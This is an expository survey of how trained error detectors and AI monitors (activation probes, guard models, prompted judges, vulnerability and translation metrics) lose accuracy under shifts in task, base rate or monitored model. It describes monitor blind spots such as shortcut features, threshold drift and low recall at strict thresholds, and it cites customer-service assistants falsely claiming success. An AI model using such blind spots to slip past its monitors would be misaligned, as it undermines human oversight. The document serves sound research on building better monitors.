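# How well fine-tuned error detectors carry over to new tasks and deployments

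## What an error detector learns and what can change around it

An error detector is a model or rule that scores how likely another system's behaviour is to be wrong or unsafe. Companies that run language models at scale need detectors because nobody can read every conversation. Engineers call a detector a monitor when it runs during deployment, and the system it checks is the monitored model. Most detectors are models trained on labelled examples to distinguish cases in which the monitored model failed from cases in which it did not. Such a detector can do very well on new cases from the same collection but poorly on a new task, a new client or a newer version of the monitored model.

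A customer asks an airline's customer-service assistant for a refund. The assistant replies that $686 has gone back to the card, but the airline's database has no record of any refund. This case comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of 9,876 recorded runs in which assistants built on eight model families handled simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The airline would want a detector that flags such replies before the customer discovers the error.

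### The label belongs to a model as well as to an input

Write x for the input (the customer's request and whatever records the assistant can consult), f for the monitored model, f(x) for its output and Ω(x) for the right output. The label that the detector should predict is

z = 1 if f(x) ≠ Ω(x), and z = 0 otherwise.

An assistant that takes actions is "right" when it leaves the database in the state the task required. The benchmark behind Advani's data grades each run this way.

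The label z depends on both x and f. Suppose a customer with a basic fare asks whether the ticket allows changes, and the fare rules forbid them. The assistant answers yes, so z = 1. If the customer held a flexible fare, the same answer would be correct and z would be 0. The label would also be 0 if the customer had the basic fare but an updated assistant f′ answered no, even though the request and the records would be the same as in the first case. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the label this way for image classifiers. It notes that a network with different weights will probably fail on different inputs, so the perfect monitor for f is generally not the perfect monitor for f′.

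To build their training set, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked a language model questions with known answers, let it answer freely, and labeled each response by comparing it with the known answer. (They use 1 for a correct answer, the reverse of the convention here.) A second model would need its own run and labels, because it would get different questions wrong.

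Error detection in this sense differs from novelty detection, which flags input unlike the training data whether or not it leads to a failure. One image classifier in the paper by Guérin and colleagues correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and 80.4% of them after a brightness change that makes them look plainly unusual. A novelty detector that rejected all the altered pictures and accepted all the ordinary ones would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, and would miss the errors on about 6% of the ordinary pictures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) keeps this distinction for vision-based landing systems.

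### Probes, text classifiers, guard models and prompted judges

A probe is a small classifier that takes as its input the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes internally while it processes text. In the simplest version, one layer of the network supplies a vector hⱼ for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probe's score is

s = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b ),

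where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits only the weights w and the constant b. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs next to nothing to run. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving against language-model monitors of similar accuracy at about six orders of magnitude. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, report a factor of more than 10,000. The price is that a probe needs access to the model's internals, and that its weights have a meaning only for the network on which someone fitted them.

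Fine-tuned text classifiers need no such access. They read the request, the reply or the whole exchange, and they vary widely in size. Advani's simplest ones count words and word pairs and pass the counts to a standard statistical model; one takes 1.19 milliseconds per conversation on an ordinary processor. Advani also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, which did no better than the word-count classifiers on unfamiliar tasks. At the large end, McKenzie and colleagues took complete language models, replaced the last layer with a classification layer and retrained all the layers on labelled examples.

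A guard model is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe, usually to release as a ready-made filter. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists the main families, including Meta's Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard comes in versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes its generative version as taking either the user's prompt or the model's response and returning a label of safe, unsafe or controversial, together with a category of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe, so the operator has to decide how to treat them. Guard models are mostly the wrong tool for the airline, because a courteous message about a refund that never happened is false but not unsafe in its wording.

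The remaining option, a prompted judge, needs no labelled failures. It is a general language model prompted in words to decide whether a conversation contains an error. Kramár and colleagues attach the conversation to a fixed prompt and parse the verdict, while McKenzie and colleagues give the model two possible continuations, one for each verdict, and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Judges are slower and more expensive than the other options. A call took about four seconds in Advani's study, and Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of serving that traffic.

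This is why trained detectors remain in use even though general models are now so strong, and why companies often run a cheap detector before an expensive one. In the Google system, the probe's very high and very low scores are final, and the uncertain cases, about 8%, go to a prompted Gemini model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) similarly pairs a linear probe with a separate fine-tuned classifier. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys how large laboratories screen traffic, Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference, while the probe-first system adds roughly 1%.

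### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Researchers most often report a detector's quality as AUROC, the chance that it gives a random failure a higher score than a random success. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The measure is convenient because it needs no decision about when to raise an alarm. An airline has to make that decision, though. It picks a threshold τ, and every reply with a score above τ goes to a human. Three quantities then matter:

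- recall, r = P(s > τ | z = 1), the share of wrong replies that the detector flags;
- false-positive rate, φ = P(s > τ | z = 0), the share of sound replies that it flags by mistake;
- precision, P(z = 1 | s > τ), the share of flags that point to a wrong reply.

A detector can rank examples well and still miss many of them at a threshold strict enough to keep false positives rare. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. When they allowed only 1% false positives on the test data, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model baseline detected 55%. They conclude that neither is suitable as a standalone monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could serve as a first filter at a threshold that allows more false positives.

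A threshold can also stop working while the detector still ranks wrong replies above sound ones. Suppose an airline's detector scores sound replies about flights between 0.1 and 0.4 and wrong ones between 0.6 and 0.8, and the airline sets the threshold τ at 0.5. The airline then adds hotel bookings, where unfamiliar vocabulary raises every score by 0.2. Wrong replies still score above sound ones, so AUROC on the hotel conversations is a perfect 1.0, but the detector now flags any sound reply that would have scored above 0.3 without the shift. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem in a detector of machine-written text, which has a strong AUROC but flags most human writing from unseen domains at a usable threshold. Recalibration, which means resetting the threshold or the score scale with data from the new setting, can fix a uniform shift like this but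 not a ranking that has broken down.

### Three changes

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted out the vocabulary for what happens when training data and later data differ. In the notation used here, the joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways,

P(x, z) = P(z | x) P(x) = P(x | z) P(z),

and a change in the setting can act on any of these terms.

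The inputs may change, for example when a retailer adopts the airline's assistant and requests concern parcels instead of seats, or when customers begin to paste in long email threads. If P(x) changes while P(z | x) stays the same, this is called covariate shift. A detector that had learned the true rule for z on every possible input would be unaffected, but real detectors learn a rule that fits their training data, and how that rule behaves on other inputs is largely an accident of training. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) shows how to isolate such a change for detectors of faulty program code. In one test, the detectors are trained on algorithmic puzzles and evaluated on practical tasks that call software libraries. In another, the problems come from the same pool and only the programming language differs.

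A second possibility is that failures become rarer or more common, or that different kinds of failure come to dominate. The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, and in Advani's data it is about 22% for airline and retail and 11% for telecom. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "prior probability shift" for a change in P(z) while P(x | z) stays fixed. A change in the failure mix, the proportions in which different kinds of failure occur, falls outside that definition because it alters P(x | z = 1). Of the airline failures, 45% were false successes like the phantom refund, 38% were honest failures in which the assistant admitted that it could not finish the job, and 17% were ambiguous. In telecom, the figures were 3%, 79% and 18%. Advani suspects that false claims are rare there because the simulated telecom customer can check the state of the system independently, but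 this remains a guess because the data include only one such domain. Whatever the reason, a detector that had learned to recognise confident claims of success would have few false ones to catch in telecom.

Lastly, the monitored model may change from f to f′. The requests stay the same, but f′ gets some right that f got wrong and some wrong that f got right, so P(z | x) changes. The textbook name for this is concept shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it the hardest of the three standard types of shift to deal with. The name fits a little awkwardly, since the airline's idea of a wrong answer has not changed. A new model also phrases its replies differently and computes different activations, so the detector's inputs change along with the labels.

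These changes rarely happen alone. Since x and f together determine z, the base rate changes only if the requests or the model change. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot arm places a cube in a tray and an unchanged vision-language model judges the result from a camera image. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among the failures in which the arm never let go of the cube, a larger share now ended with the cube below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube. The judge passed 50.0% of the failures in which the arm never let go, up from 31.1% before training. Undetected failures of this type still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, because the arm failed this way much less often. Whether monitoring got better or worse depends on which of these two rates matters to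 the operator.

### What the base rate and the failure mix do to the numbers

Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)φ).

Suppose the airline's detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it scores 10,000 replies from each of two assistants, one that is wrong 20% of the time and one that is wrong 2% of the time.

| | 20% of replies wrong | 2% of replies wrong |
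|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong replies flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Sound replies | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Sound replies flagged | 400 | 490 |
| Precision | 1,800 / 2,200 ≈ 82% | 180 / 670 ≈ 27% |

Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC are the same in both columns, but the share of flags in which staff find an error falls from 82% to roughly a quarter. To get back to 82%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, a twelfth of its current rate.

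Researchers often test on balanced data, where precision is higher than it would be if positive cases were rare. The test sets of McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, are half high-stakes and half not. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, calculated how the base rate affects precision for tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. Of the independent tools they compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, with a recall of 47.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.0%. Those rates imply a precision of about 92% in their main development set, where 54% of the references are false, but only about 16% when 2% are false, which they consider realistic for a conference. To account for this effect, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting unethical actions by language models before they happen, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. No model it tested caught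 at least three quarters of the cases while keeping precision at 70% or more.

The failure mix works on recall instead. Suppose that the detector catches 95% of type A failures, phantom refunds, and 20% of type B failures, in which the assistant misquotes a fare rule in an otherwise unremarkable reply. Overall recall is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs:

- with 90% type A and 10% type B, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%;
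- with 10% type A and 90% type B, 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5%.

The detector handles each type exactly as before, and the overall base rate need not have changed. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the mix of types, because overall AUROC is also a weighted average over them. If AUROC is 0.98 on type A and 0.60 on type B, the same reversal lowers the overall figure from 0.94 to 0.64. Such unevenness is common. Kim and colleagues found that most language models catch nearly all the crude fabrications, such as placeholder authors or a nonexistent conference, and do worst on real papers with swapped author lists or a word or two changed in the title. A single recall figure therefore holds only for the mix of failures it was measured on.

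### Shortcuts

A detector's behaviour often rests on a shortcut, a feature that goes with failure in the training data but does not make something a failure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify them by position. They also describe a pneumonia classifier for X-rays that recognised which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Suppose most of the airline's recorded failures involve refunds. A detector can then score well by reacting to the word "refund", regardless of whether money moved.

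The usual test for a learned model is to split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. This guards against memorisation but cannot reveal a shortcut. Refund requests make up about the same proportion of the failures in both parts, so the rule "refund means trouble" scores about as well on the test part as on the training part. The rule the airline wanted would also score well, so the test cannot show which rule the detector follows. More conversations from the same source would not help, because they contain the same correlation. Distinguishing the rules requires cases where they give different predictions, which here are refunds that went through and seat changes that failed.

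Detectors for language models have many possible shortcuts. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found that a rule based only on response length almost perfectly detects failures in which a model repeats itself endlessly. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that probes that seem to show whether a model recognizes it is being tested may be responding to the layout of benchmark prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier work showing that probes for malicious input can exceed 98% on familiar data and yet have learned trigger words and patterns of instruction. To remove shortcuts before training, McKenzie and colleagues ran a simple word-count classifier over their synthetic data and dropped the examples that words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away. This kind of filter ignores word order, so it misses any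 shortcut that lies in how a prompt is arranged.

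## Earlier evidence from software-vulnerability detectors and translation metrics

Researchers in computer security and machine translation were training error detectors years before anyone used them to monitor chatbots, and both found that detectors with good test scores often no longer scored well when the material changed. A vulnerability detector reads a function, a self-contained block of program code, and predicts whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The errors it looks for were made by programmers rather than a monitored model. A translation metric reads a machine translation and predicts how highly a human would rate it.

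### Vulnerability detectors on unfamiliar code

Papers on vulnerability detection usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall r:

F1 = 2Pr / (P + r).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For instance, a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% give an F1 of 18%. Since precision depends on the base rate, F1 does too. A detector that flags every function gets an F1 of 67% on a test set where half the functions are vulnerable, and 6% on one where 3% are. Comparing F1 across test sets with different base rates is therefore risky, though many papers in this field do it.

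By 2020 several detectors had reported accuracies of up to 95%. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested four of them on real code, including a new dataset from the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system. Used as released, the detectors performed about 73% worse on average than their papers had reported. The precision of one, VulDeePecker, fell from 86.9% to 11.12%. Retraining on the real code should have removed most of the mismatch between training and test data, yet performance was still about 54% below the published figures. Most of the shortfall therefore came from inflated published scores rather than from moving the detectors to new code. The original datasets contained up to 68% duplicates, so a detector could score well by memorizing functions. Many of their examples were artificial and much simpler than real code,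 and vulnerable functions were far more common in them than in ordinary software.

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, isolated the effect of unfamiliar projects more cleanly. They used Big-Vul, which contains 188,636 functions from more than 300 open-source projects, 10,900 of them labeled vulnerable. In each of five rounds, they set aside whole projects with at least 10,000 functions in total as one test set, then split the remaining functions at random into training, validation and a second test set. They tested each model on both sets, one from projects it had trained on and one from projects it had not. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.11 lower on the unfamiliar projects on average and 0.32 lower in the worst case. More varied training data did not help in a related experiment. Five of six models had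 a higher median score after training on 76,000 functions from Chrome alone than after training on the same number from about 50 projects.

### What the detectors had learned

Steenhoek and colleagues suspected that the models relied on a project's style, language features or naming conventions. They used explanation tools to find the ten lines of each function that mattered most to a prediction. In one case LineVul, a detector built by fine-tuning a language model for code, correctly flagged a function that reserves memory and never releases it. The ten lines included the function's opening line, lines with error codes and several uses of the variable name_len, but not the line that reserves the memory. Across the models, the word "error" was 2.79 times as frequent in the important lines as in the functions overall. Some models correctly flagged vulnerable functions even when the flawed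 code had been cut off to fit the model's input limit.

The labels are also unreliable. Dataset builders usually label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but such fixes often change functions unrelated to the vulnerability too. In *DIVERSEVUL*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) checked a small sample by hand and found that only 25% of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" labels were correct. Half of the functions had nothing to do with the vulnerability. LineVul nevertheless reaches an F1 of about 91% on Big-Vul. To match mostly wrong labels so closely, it must be detecting something besides vulnerabilities, perhaps traits of the code that security fixes tend to change.

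However well a detector analyzes single functions, it can still mislabel them, because the right label can depend on code elsewhere in the project. *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a function that passes a user's raw input to a database, which is dangerous on its own but safe in a project that cleans all input beforehand. If the detector sees only the function x, then P(z | x) differs between the two projects, and no rule based on x alone can be right in both. More training data from other projects would not remove this source of error, but showing the detector more of the surrounding code might.

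### Silence in new projects, false alarms in whole codebases

Chen and colleagues built the DiverseVul dataset to see whether more data would help. They merged it with five earlier datasets, for a total of 523,956 functions from 933 projects, and held out 95 projects for testing. CodeT5 Small, a language model pretrained on code, had an F1 of about 49% on projects seen in training and 9.4% on the held-out ones. None of the other ten model designs scored above 12% there.

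A different Chakraborty, with Arumugam and colleagues (2024), ran a second large test in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. They introduced Real-Vul, a dataset that contains the entire code of ten projects instead of just the parts near a security fix. They trained on the earliest 80% of each project's vulnerabilities and tested on the latest 20%. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions among more than 914,000, a base rate of about 0.12%. The other functions are labeled "uncertain" because some may contain undiscovered flaws.

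| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 Small | random split | 48% | 42% | 45% |
| CodeT5 Small | unseen projects | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| LineVul | Real-Vul | 1% | 90% | 2% |

The two detectors failed in opposite ways. CodeT5 Small flagged functions less often on unseen projects, which lowered its false-positive rate from 3.9% to 1.8% but meant it missed 93% of the vulnerable functions. LineVul still flagged most vulnerable functions in Real-Vul, but it also flagged 114,629 non-vulnerable functions. Its measured recall may be too high, because Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from Big-Vul, and LineVul had trained on a random 80% of Big-Vul.

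The lower base rate explains only part of LineVul's drop in precision from 96% on Big-Vul to 1% on Real-Vul. LineVul's precision and recall on Big-Vul imply a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. By the formula given earlier, the same rate would yield a precision of about 32% on Real-Vul, where vulnerable functions are much rarer. Precision fell further because the false-positive rate rose to more than 10%. The non-vulnerable functions in LineVul's Big-Vul training data all came from code near security fixes, which is a poor sample of the code in a whole project.

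Simple remedies recovered some of the loss. When Chen and colleagues gave vulnerable functions more weight in training, CodeT5 Small's F1 on unseen projects rose from 9.4% to 17.2%. Sampling equally from every project did not help. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues retrained LineVul on equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions from Real-Vul, which raised its F1 to 20%. They then added variants of the vulnerable functions with "dead code", lines that don't affect what a program does, to make particular words less reliable clues. F1 rose to 46%, with 37% precision and 65% recall. The improvement suggests that LineVul had relied too heavily on particular words, although a direct test of that explanation found no significant difference between its false alarms and its correct ones.

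### PrimeVul and the claim of a breakthrough

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter labels and fewer duplicates. About 3% of its functions are vulnerable. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.26% F1 on Big-Vul but 3.09% on PrimeVul.

A year later, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Context Matter*, reported 87% and 89% on PrimeVul for two fine-tuned models, only 4 to 6 points below the same architectures' scores on Big-Vul. They credit a cleaner and more varied training set called VulGate, models that can read longer functions, and "hard negatives", which are safe functions that differ from vulnerable ones by as little as one line. Training on such near-identical pairs should make some shortcuts less useful, but the PrimeVul result is weak evidence that the detectors carry over to new projects.

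One reason is that the models had probably trained on other functions from many of the same projects as the test functions, which is the easier of the two conditions in the experiment by Steenhoek and colleagues. Safdar and colleagues removed any overlap with their training, validation and test samples, but they do not report holding out whole projects. VulGate draws on ten earlier datasets, including PrimeVul itself. According to *Learning to Focus* (2025), PrimeVul combines data from Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, all of which also went into VulGate. The test set is also puzzlingly large, with 7,422 vulnerable functions, more than the 6,968 that the same paper lists for all of PrimeVul.

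The other reason is the base rate. About half of the functions in this test are vulnerable, compared with 3% in PrimeVul itself. The better model had a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 91.3%, and it wrongly flagged about 14% of the sound functions. If its recall and false-positive rate held at PrimeVul's base rate, precision would be about 17% and F1 about 28%. Safdar and colleagues compare their F1 of 89% with an earlier score of 21% for a related model on PrimeVul, but most of that gap would disappear if the base rates matched.

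The other two tests are more informative about transfer. On 78 vulnerable and 1,805 non-vulnerable functions from Linux in 2024 and 2025, the better model reached an F1 of 76.4%, with a precision of 93.7% and a recall of 64.1%. This is a good result given how few of the functions were vulnerable, and it suggests that a detector can carry over to later code from a project like Linux, which is well represented in the older datasets. On 300 functions that the language model Claude wrote for the test, half of them vulnerable, the two models had F1 scores of 64.8% and 17.25%, both below the 67% that flagging every function would have scored.

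Other recent work on fine-tuned detectors is less encouraging. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested detectors on vulnerabilities from a later period than their training data and found F1 scores between 3.47% and 8.65%. Some flagged almost every function, with recall near 100% and precision of about 2%. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) trained simple detectors on FFmpeg, a video tool, and tested them on QEMU, a system emulator. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.42 to 0.44, compared with about 0.64 on a random split. Giving variables and functions neutral names raised the area by at most 0.03, so project-specific names account for only a small part of the loss in this case.

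*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) reports that unusual conventions in unfamiliar projects moved repaired functions closer to the vulnerable training examples in a detector's internal vector space, and the detector raised false alarms. The study also tested detectors on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. Across projects, the detectors labelled both correctly in only 18.9% of pairs, while labelling each function at random would get 25% right.

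Wang and Huang prompt several general language models in sequence instead of training one. They report an F1 of 82.5% on pairs from PrimeVul. However, their system first receives both versions of the function, a description of the vulnerability and the developer's note on the repair. It uses these to write a rule, which one of the models then applies to each version. Someone searching for unknown flaws would not have this information, so the result does not show how well prompted models would find such flaws.

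### How people train a translation metric

In the research on code, the effect of fine-tuning is hard to separate from the effects of bad labels and shifting base rates. Translation researchers could isolate the effect of fine-tuning better because they have metrics that use the same pretrained network with and without fine-tuning on human ratings.

The oldest automatic metrics need no training. BLEU, chrF and TER compare a translation with a human reference by counting shared words or characters, or the edits needed to turn one into the other. COMET, a widely used fine-tuned metric, instead starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a network pretrained on text in many languages. The network turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors u, v and w. A small additional network g takes these vectors and their combinations and outputs a score. Training minimises the squared distance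 from the human ratings y,

(1/N) Σᵢ (g(uᵢ, vᵢ, wᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The ratings come in two rounds. In the first, people give each translation an overall score. In the second, experts mark every error and its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. A variant called COMET-QE works without a reference translation, which makes it closer to a monitor, since nobody has a reference for a sentence that a customer has just typed.

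Most ratings come from WMT, an annual machine-translation conference that also runs a competition between metrics. Fine-tuned metrics did best in its recent rounds. In 2022, when the test covered news, online shopping, social media and conversation, the organisers called them "not only better, but also robust to different domains". But WMT tends to reuse its domains, so metrics trained on earlier rounds had often seen ratings for similar text.

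### From news to biomedical text

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested the organisers' claim on biomedical abstracts. Linguists with experience in medical texts made about 25,000 judgements of the output of 21 translation systems in 11 language directions, and professional translators wrote new references. Fluency problems made up 66% of errors, compared with 47% in WMT's data, and accuracy problems made up 18%, compared with 44%.

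The study measures a metric by Kendall's τ, which counts how often the metric and the human raters put two translations in the same order. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the metric's order is unrelated to the humans'. The raw values are hard to compare between domains because they also depend on how good and how varied the translations are. Zouhar and colleagues therefore looked at how far each metric was ahead of the word-matching metrics on the same text. Averaging their individual results by type gives:

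| Type of metric | τ on WMT text | τ on biomedical text | Lead over word matching, WMT | Lead, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BLEU, chrF, TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| Pretrained, not fine-tuned on ratings | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Prompted language model | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |

The fine-tuned metrics lost almost two thirds of their lead, while the pretrained metrics without such fine-tuning extended theirs. The clearest comparison is between COMET and BERTScore, because both use XLM-RoBERTa but only COMET was fine-tuned on human ratings. BERTScore measures how similar a translation's word vectors are to those of the reference. It rose from 0.216 on WMT to 0.227 on biomedical text, while the version of COMET trained on both rounds of ratings fell from 0.328 to 0.249.

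The researchers ran three further experiments to find out why COMET was comparatively weak on biomedical text. They first trained XLM-RoBERTa on more biomedical text, without ratings. BERTScore improved and COMET did not, so the problem was not that the underlying network had seen too little biomedical text. Next, they varied how long COMET trained on WMT ratings, to test whether this training eroded an initial ability to judge biomedical text. Longer training did not make COMET sharply worse, and it was comparatively weak on this text at every stage. Finally, they added biomedical ratings to the training data. A thousand of them raised τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and 6,000 raised it to 0.328. COMET's design can evidently handle biomedical text, but it needs training ratings beyond those from WMT.

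These results cover only one new domain, and the method assumes that word-matching metrics work equally well everywhere. That is doubtful, since BLEU rose from 0.134 to 0.213 between the two domains while TER fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The prompted metrics also lost their whole lead, although nobody had fine-tuned them on WMT ratings for this study. Their underlying models were closed, so their training data is unknown. The best version of COMET still had the highest τ of any metric on biomedical text, 0.284, so an operator with no ratings from the new domain would have been better off keeping COMET than returning to BLEU. This is a much milder failure than that of the code detectors, which in many cases became useless.

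### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

Developers now know about the domain problem and often collect their own ratings to address it. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) describes a version of COMET fine-tuned on in-house ratings, which agrees better with human judgement on the developers' internal texts than the public version does. But such ratings are expensive. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* that metrics that don't use a reference translation are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because they depend on scarce expert annotations, while translation systems can learn from plentiful translated text.

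Newer versions still have weaknesses. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested a translation system that was instructed to suit its audience. A prompted judge rated the resulting translations higher than those produced without the instruction, while XCOMET, a successor to COMET, rated them lower. The two disagreed in 21–50% of cases on conversations and social media but in only about 10% on more formal text. XCOMET tended to give good informal translations lower scores, which may be partly because the reference translations were rather formal. *LocQE* (2026) cites an analysis which found that human raters make largely independent errors, which average out over many ratings, whereas different metrics tend to be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between two metrics is therefore weak evidence that either is right in a new domain.

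Fine-tuned metrics do handle some kinds of corruption better. *REBEAL* (2026) corrupted translations in seven ways and counted how often a metric scored the corrupted version above the clean one. On average, the large fine-tuned metrics MetricX-24-XXL and xCOMET-XXL did so in 7% and 8% of cases, compared with 15% for chrF and BERTScore. But when named entities were swapped, the two fine-tuned metrics scored the corrupted version higher in 23% and 27% of cases, a weakness that matters in practice.

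## Hallucination detectors moved between datasets and tasks

A hallucination is a plausible-sounding statement by a language model that is false or has no support in the model's source documents. Researchers use the word in different ways, so two datasets of "hallucinations" can contain quite different failures. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey that found 31 frameworks for defining hallucination, and they use the word for every kind of error.

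Most of the detectors below are probes. Some researchers had argued that a model's activations contain a universal signal of truth. If so, a probe trained on trivia questions should also catch errors in arithmetic or in summaries, and it should not have the trouble that COMET had with biomedical text.

### Building a hallucination probe

The recipe of Orgad and colleagues has four steps:

1. Collect and label the model's replies to several thousand questions, as described earlier, and drop refusals.
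2. Find the exact answer within the reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", it is "Hartford". A language model does this where simple text matching fails.
3. Record the activation vector h at the last token of the exact answer, in every layer.
4. For each layer, fit a logistic regression, P(correct) = σ(w·h + b), and keep the layer that does best on validation questions.

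How well a probe detects errors depends heavily on the choice of token. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe on the last token of the reply had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral-7b-instruct, a small open model. Moving the probe to the exact answer raised this to 0.85. The same method reached 0.92 on both a set of mathematical word problems and Winobias, where the model has to link a pronoun to one of two professions.

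The full study covered four models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b) and ten datasets. The other seven datasets contained multi-step questions with and without Wikipedia text, real Google queries, film roles, common-sense puzzles, inferences from one sentence to another, and film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

### How much transfer was left after subtracting a baseline

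Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. For Mistral-7b-instruct, most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which seemed to support a universal signal. But a much simpler detector also does better than chance on many of these datasets. It measures confidence by the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer as it wrote it. This baseline needs no labelled failures and has an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA. A probe trained on another dataset that reaches 0.70 on TriviaQA has picked up something related to error, but the operator would do better with the baseline.

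Orgad and colleagues subtracted the baseline's AUROC from each cell of the grid and found little gain left, since transferred probes rarely beat the baseline. They conclude that the apparent transfer probably came from information already present in the model's output scores, and that earlier evidence for a universal signal may be overstated. Equal AUROCs do not quite prove this, because two detectors can each rank 70% of pairs correctly but be right about different pairs. Combining a transferred probe with the baseline would show whether the probe adds anything. Comparing AUROCs is still the right test for someone choosing between the probe and the baseline.

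The grid also overstates transfer in two ways. First, its cells contain max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.30 on the new dataset counts as 0.70. This was meant to credit probes that had found a real signal whose direction is reversed in the new data, but an operator learns of the reversal only after labelling new cases, and until then the detector mostly flags correct answers. The formula also raises the scores of probes that found nothing. If probes with no real connection to the new task had AUROCs normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would average 0.5 + 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.58, under this scoring. Second, each probe used the layer and token that worked best on the new dataset, and finding these also takes labels from that dataset. Even with both choices favouring transfer, little of it remained after the subtraction.

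Probes did transfer to some tasks, mainly those that call for similar abilities. They carried over among TriviaQA, multi-step questions and questions about film roles, all of which require the model to recall facts. They also carried over among Winobias, common-sense puzzles and sentence inference. Orgad and colleagues therefore describe the activations as containing several "skill-specific" signals of error, each tied to a way of producing answers. They grouped the tasks this way after seeing the results, and the grouping does not explain everything, such as why transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics worked better in one direction than in the other.

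Detectors that learn how much weight to give each layer can also fail to transfer. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, explored 130 variants of a network that learns these weights. The selected designs beat earlier probes on average, with an F1 of up to 0.82 on one benchmark, but they did not transfer between the three benchmarks tested. Training on two benchmarks in succession, or freezing the layer weights after training on the first, reduced the drop in performance only in some cases.

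### The shortcut in RAGTruth

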